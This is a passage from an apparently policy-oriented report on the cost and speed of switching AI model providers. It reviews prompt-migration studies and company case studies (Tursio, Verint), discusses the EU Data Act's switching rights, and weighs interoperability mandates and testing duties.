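| APPS | 12.0 | 32.7 | 36.4 | 10.0 | 11.1 |
| xCodeEval | 37.0 | 66.0 | 74.8 | 21.4 | 24.5 |
| CodeContests | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 20.2 | 23.8 |

With the old prompt, o3 beat GPT-4o on four of the five tests. Llama did worse than GPT-4o on four, both with the old prompt and after PromptBridge had adapted it. On HumanEval, adapting the prompt recovered only about half of the score lost by switching to Llama. The choice of replacement mattered more than the wording of the prompt. These models are now old, but the pattern matters for revocation because a regulator that withdraws the most capable models may leave customers with weaker ones.

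Other studies find that the result depends on the pair of models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved tuned prompts among 11 models and found that accuracy averaged 1.4 percent lower than with each model's usual prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such moves helped and 16 hurt. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) reports that shortened prompts usually worked on other models, but one prompt failed on all five of them.

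In *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models*, Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the mixed results. In their work on product listings at Amazon, task descriptions carried over reliably between models, but the parts of a prompt that control the answer's format often needed changes. Automating those changes cut the manual work by 97 percent.

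An agent's stored notes may preserve some of its behaviour when it moves to another model. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) moved agents among three models. Agents moved to Google's Gemma tended to keep behaving as before, while those moved to GLM behaved more like GLM does by itself. Exporting an agent's notes therefore does not guarantee that it will behave the same way on a new model.

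### Two products that had to move

Benchmarks don't measure how long a business needs to switch models, but in *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) give a figure for their own company, Tursio. Its product turns plain-English questions into database searches and makes 33 model calls for an average question. Tursio built the product on GPT-4-32k, which OpenAI retired with a year's notice. Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, but OpenAI soon gave three months' notice that it would retire that model too, so Tursio had to move again, to GPT-4.1.

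With the old prompts, the product passed 97.3 percent of its tests on GPT-4.5-preview and 98 percent on GPT-4.1, down from 100 percent. Some failures were obvious, such as when GPT-4.5-preview added remarks like "could not find", which Tursio's software could not read. Others would have been easy to miss. For example, when asked how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 left out the command that sorts the results.

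Tursio's staff rewrote the prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, and the product then passed every test on GPT-4.1. Because they kept rewriting until it passed, the result is little evidence of how the product handles questions outside the tests. The first migration took a couple of months. Tursio says it can now do one in a couple of weeks, using a set of 110 test questions and a fixed procedure.

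Tursio never changed developers, so its connection to the model can hardly have been the main obstacle. Most of the two months must have gone into finding and correcting differences in the new model's behavior. The saving came from better testing, and a common request format would have contributed very little.

Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe how their company, Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was retiring, with another developer's model. Verint used Haiku in a system it sells, which answers questions for call-centre staff in about 5.3 million chats a month. Eleven possible replacements passed Verint's checks on cost, privacy and licensing. The system needs answers in XML, a format that labels each part of a text so that software can read it. Verint rejected OpenAI's two gpt-oss models because they could not produce XML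 consistently. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the same trouble until staff added examples to the prompt.

To compare the remaining models, three people marked 146 answers by hand. Casey and colleagues used these marks to estimate how often several automatic graders were wrong. They then had the most accurate one grade the full tests, and allowed for its mistakes in the margins of error. Without the human marks, Verint could have been badly misled. One standard grader, which checks whether answers are faithful to their sources, approved an estimated 90 percent of the wrong answers on one test set, though the sample included only eight wrong answers.

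Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite where the system has to process files. Both gave more correct answers than Claude 3 Haiku, and three ways of rewriting the prompt for Nova 2 Lite brought no clear improvement. This looks more encouraging than the PromptBridge results, but Verint was replacing a small, old model and had better ones to choose from, while a business that lost the best model available would have no better one to switch to.

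### Losses that an average hides

A replacement can score higher overall and still fail at something the old model did well. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how often this happens. They asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the same 900 questions, 50 times each, changing only the model name. The questions came from three benchmarks, on specialist knowledge, hard mathematics and following instructions. Xu and Wu counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

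In all nine comparisons, one for each pair of models on each benchmark, some tasks got reliably better and others got reliably worse. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for example, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but 8.3 percent of the tasks got reliably worse. A vendor that looked only at the average would have switched without seeing those losses.

Some of the losses would affect software but not people. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under a strict format check but by only 0.04 points under a lenient one. Sol followed instructions about as well as GPT-5.5 but matched the exact format less often, and a format error alone could stop the next program in the chain.

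Asking each question once is a poor way to find such changes. In the 202 cases where performance had reliably declined, a single attempt with each model showed a right answer turning into a wrong one only 87 times. Xu and Wu deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models were inconsistent, so ordinary products should see fewer changes. They collected all 135,000 answers in about two weeks, which suggests that a thorough test takes days once somebody has written the questions and decided what counts as a good answer. That preparation takes longer, but a business can do it long before it loses a model.

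### The EU Data Act

The EU already regulates switching, under a law aimed mainly at cloud computing. The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to the text on EUR-Lex. It gives customers of "data processing services" the following rights:

1. Notice. A customer can decide to leave at any time, and the contract can't demand more than two months' notice.
2. Transition. The provider then has 30 days to help the customer move to a rival or to its own servers, as CMS's *Data Act and Cloud Service Providers (Part 2)* explains. A provider that finds this technically unfeasible must justify the delay within 14 working days and finish within seven months. The service has to keep running meanwhile, and the customer can extend the period once, according to the copy of the article published by DATUREX.
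3. Export. The contract must list the data and digital assets that the customer can take, and allow at least 30 more days to retrieve them. The provider can withhold data about the internal workings of its service to protect trade secrets, provided that this doesn't impede the switch (Hannes Snellman reproduces the wording).
4. Charges. Providers may not charge for switching after 12 January 2027. They may still impose "proportionate early termination penalties", as Deloitte Legal points out, so leaving a long contract can remain expensive.

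It is not settled whether these rules cover access to a model through an API. DLA Piper (2025) expects them to cover most software, platforms and infrastructure sold over the internet, with narrow exceptions for custom-built services and trials. Garrigues evidently thinks the switching rules can apply to cloud AI systems, since it discusses how they do. The Act probably applies to a hosted model sold on standard terms, because such a model closely resembles the services DLA Piper expects to be covered.

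If it does, a business could take its conversations and fine-tuning examples when it left. The developer would probably refuse to release fine-tuned weights, arguing that they reveal its trade secrets. The Act would not require anyone to make the new model behave like the old one. Its duty to help customers get equivalent results on the new service covers only basic infrastructure, such as rented servers.

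The timetable is also wrong for an emergency. Notice and transition together take about three months and, like DORA's transition period, depend on the developer being able to keep the service running. The right to export is therefore most useful to a business that uses it early and keeps its own copies.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting some contracts signed before 12 September 2025 from most of the switching rules, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The exemption would apply if the service was custom-made or the provider was a small or medium-sized company. Infrastructure services would not be exempt, and switching charges would still end for everyone, according to Taylor Wessing. A draft opinion from a European Parliament committee (June 2026) warned that broad exemptions could weaken portability. EU member states were still negotiating their version in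 July, Greenberg Traurig reported. The changes would do little for the largest developers, which are not small and sell most of their access on standard terms. A small vendor that resells a model might benefit, and its customers would then find it harder to leave.

### Proposals aimed at AI models

The draft statute by Ramzanali and Rajan is the nearest thing to a switching law for AI models. It would ban charges for switching models or using several, stop developers from bundling a model with products that the model doesn't need, and require developers to publish their prices and their policies on refusing service. The draft includes neither a common request format nor a right to export data, so it would lower the cost of switching without making it faster. Ramzanali and Rajan do cite others, including the publisher Tim O'Reilly, who favour open protocols as a protection against monopoly.

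### Whether a mandate would change the regulator's decision

In the earlier 120-day case, immediate withdrawal costs less than the $1,825 million cost of never revoking only if switching takes less than about 91 days. A mandate would therefore have to save at least 29 days. Suppose that the connection and recovering material take 35 of the 120 days, and testing and repairs take the other 85. A common format and a ready export could save up to 35 days, which would reduce the cost of immediate withdrawal to $1,700 million. If the connection and material take only 15 days, saving all of them would still leave a cost of $2,100 million, and the regulator would still back down. Halving the 105 days of testing and repairs would instead reduce the cost to $1,350 million.

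Tursio's experience suggests that the second division is more accurate for a product with complicated prompts. The first might suit a business that has years of records stored only on a developer's servers.

An interoperability mandate could do some good even if nobody ever revoked an AI model, because vendors in Burnat and Davidson's model take more care when customers can leave easily.

#### Freezing a standard too early

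Request formats are still changing. OpenAI launched its Assistants API in 2023 and shut it down in August 2026. If a law had made it the standard in 2024, every other developer would have had to support a design that OpenAI itself dropped two years later.

The law could avoid this by standardising only text input, text output and tool calls, which nearly all models already share. Developers could offer other features in their own formats, as long as they published those formats. Legislators could also leave the drafting to engineers. For shared European data spaces, the Data Act has standards bodies write the rules and lets the European Commission step in only as "an exceptional fall-back solution". Businesses that depend on the newest features would gain least from such a modest standard, and they may find switching hardest.

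#### Spreading one security flaw

A gateway holds a business's access keys for several developers' models and sees every request that passes through it. If thousands of businesses used the same gateway, an attacker who found a flaw in it could reach all of them. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a free component for recording what a program does, similarly exposed a vast number of systems at once. If a gateway stopped working, a business that relied on it would also lose its main model and its fallback together.

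Requiring a common format but not specific software would help, because several companies could then build gateways independently. A flaw in the format itself would still affect everyone, so operators of critical functions should keep a direct connection to their fallback that bypasses the gateway. This takes little work if the format is simple.

#### Businesses that never test

The most serious objection is that most businesses might not use their freedom to switch models. In Kim's data, only 4.5 percent of the commit messages mentioned tests for the model's answers, and 11 percent of the changes added any kind of check. A gateway could make an untested switch more dangerous. If the bank's gateway automatically moved card screening to a model that nobody had tried, the service would appear to be working while it blocked the wrong cards. Thousands of gateways with the same default fallback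 could also overwhelm one rival's spare capacity.

Supporters of a mandate can reply that it makes testing easier, since a business could send the same request to two models with hardly any extra code. That would help businesses that already want to test, but others need a reason to. The law could require businesses to test critical functions regularly on a second developer's model and report the results to the regulator.

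Of these measures, the testing duty would probably shorten switching the most. A right to export material at any time would be the next most valuable, because a business can't recreate records that disappear with a developer. A common request format is the easiest to write into law, but it would save the least time, since programmers can usually write the conversion themselves.
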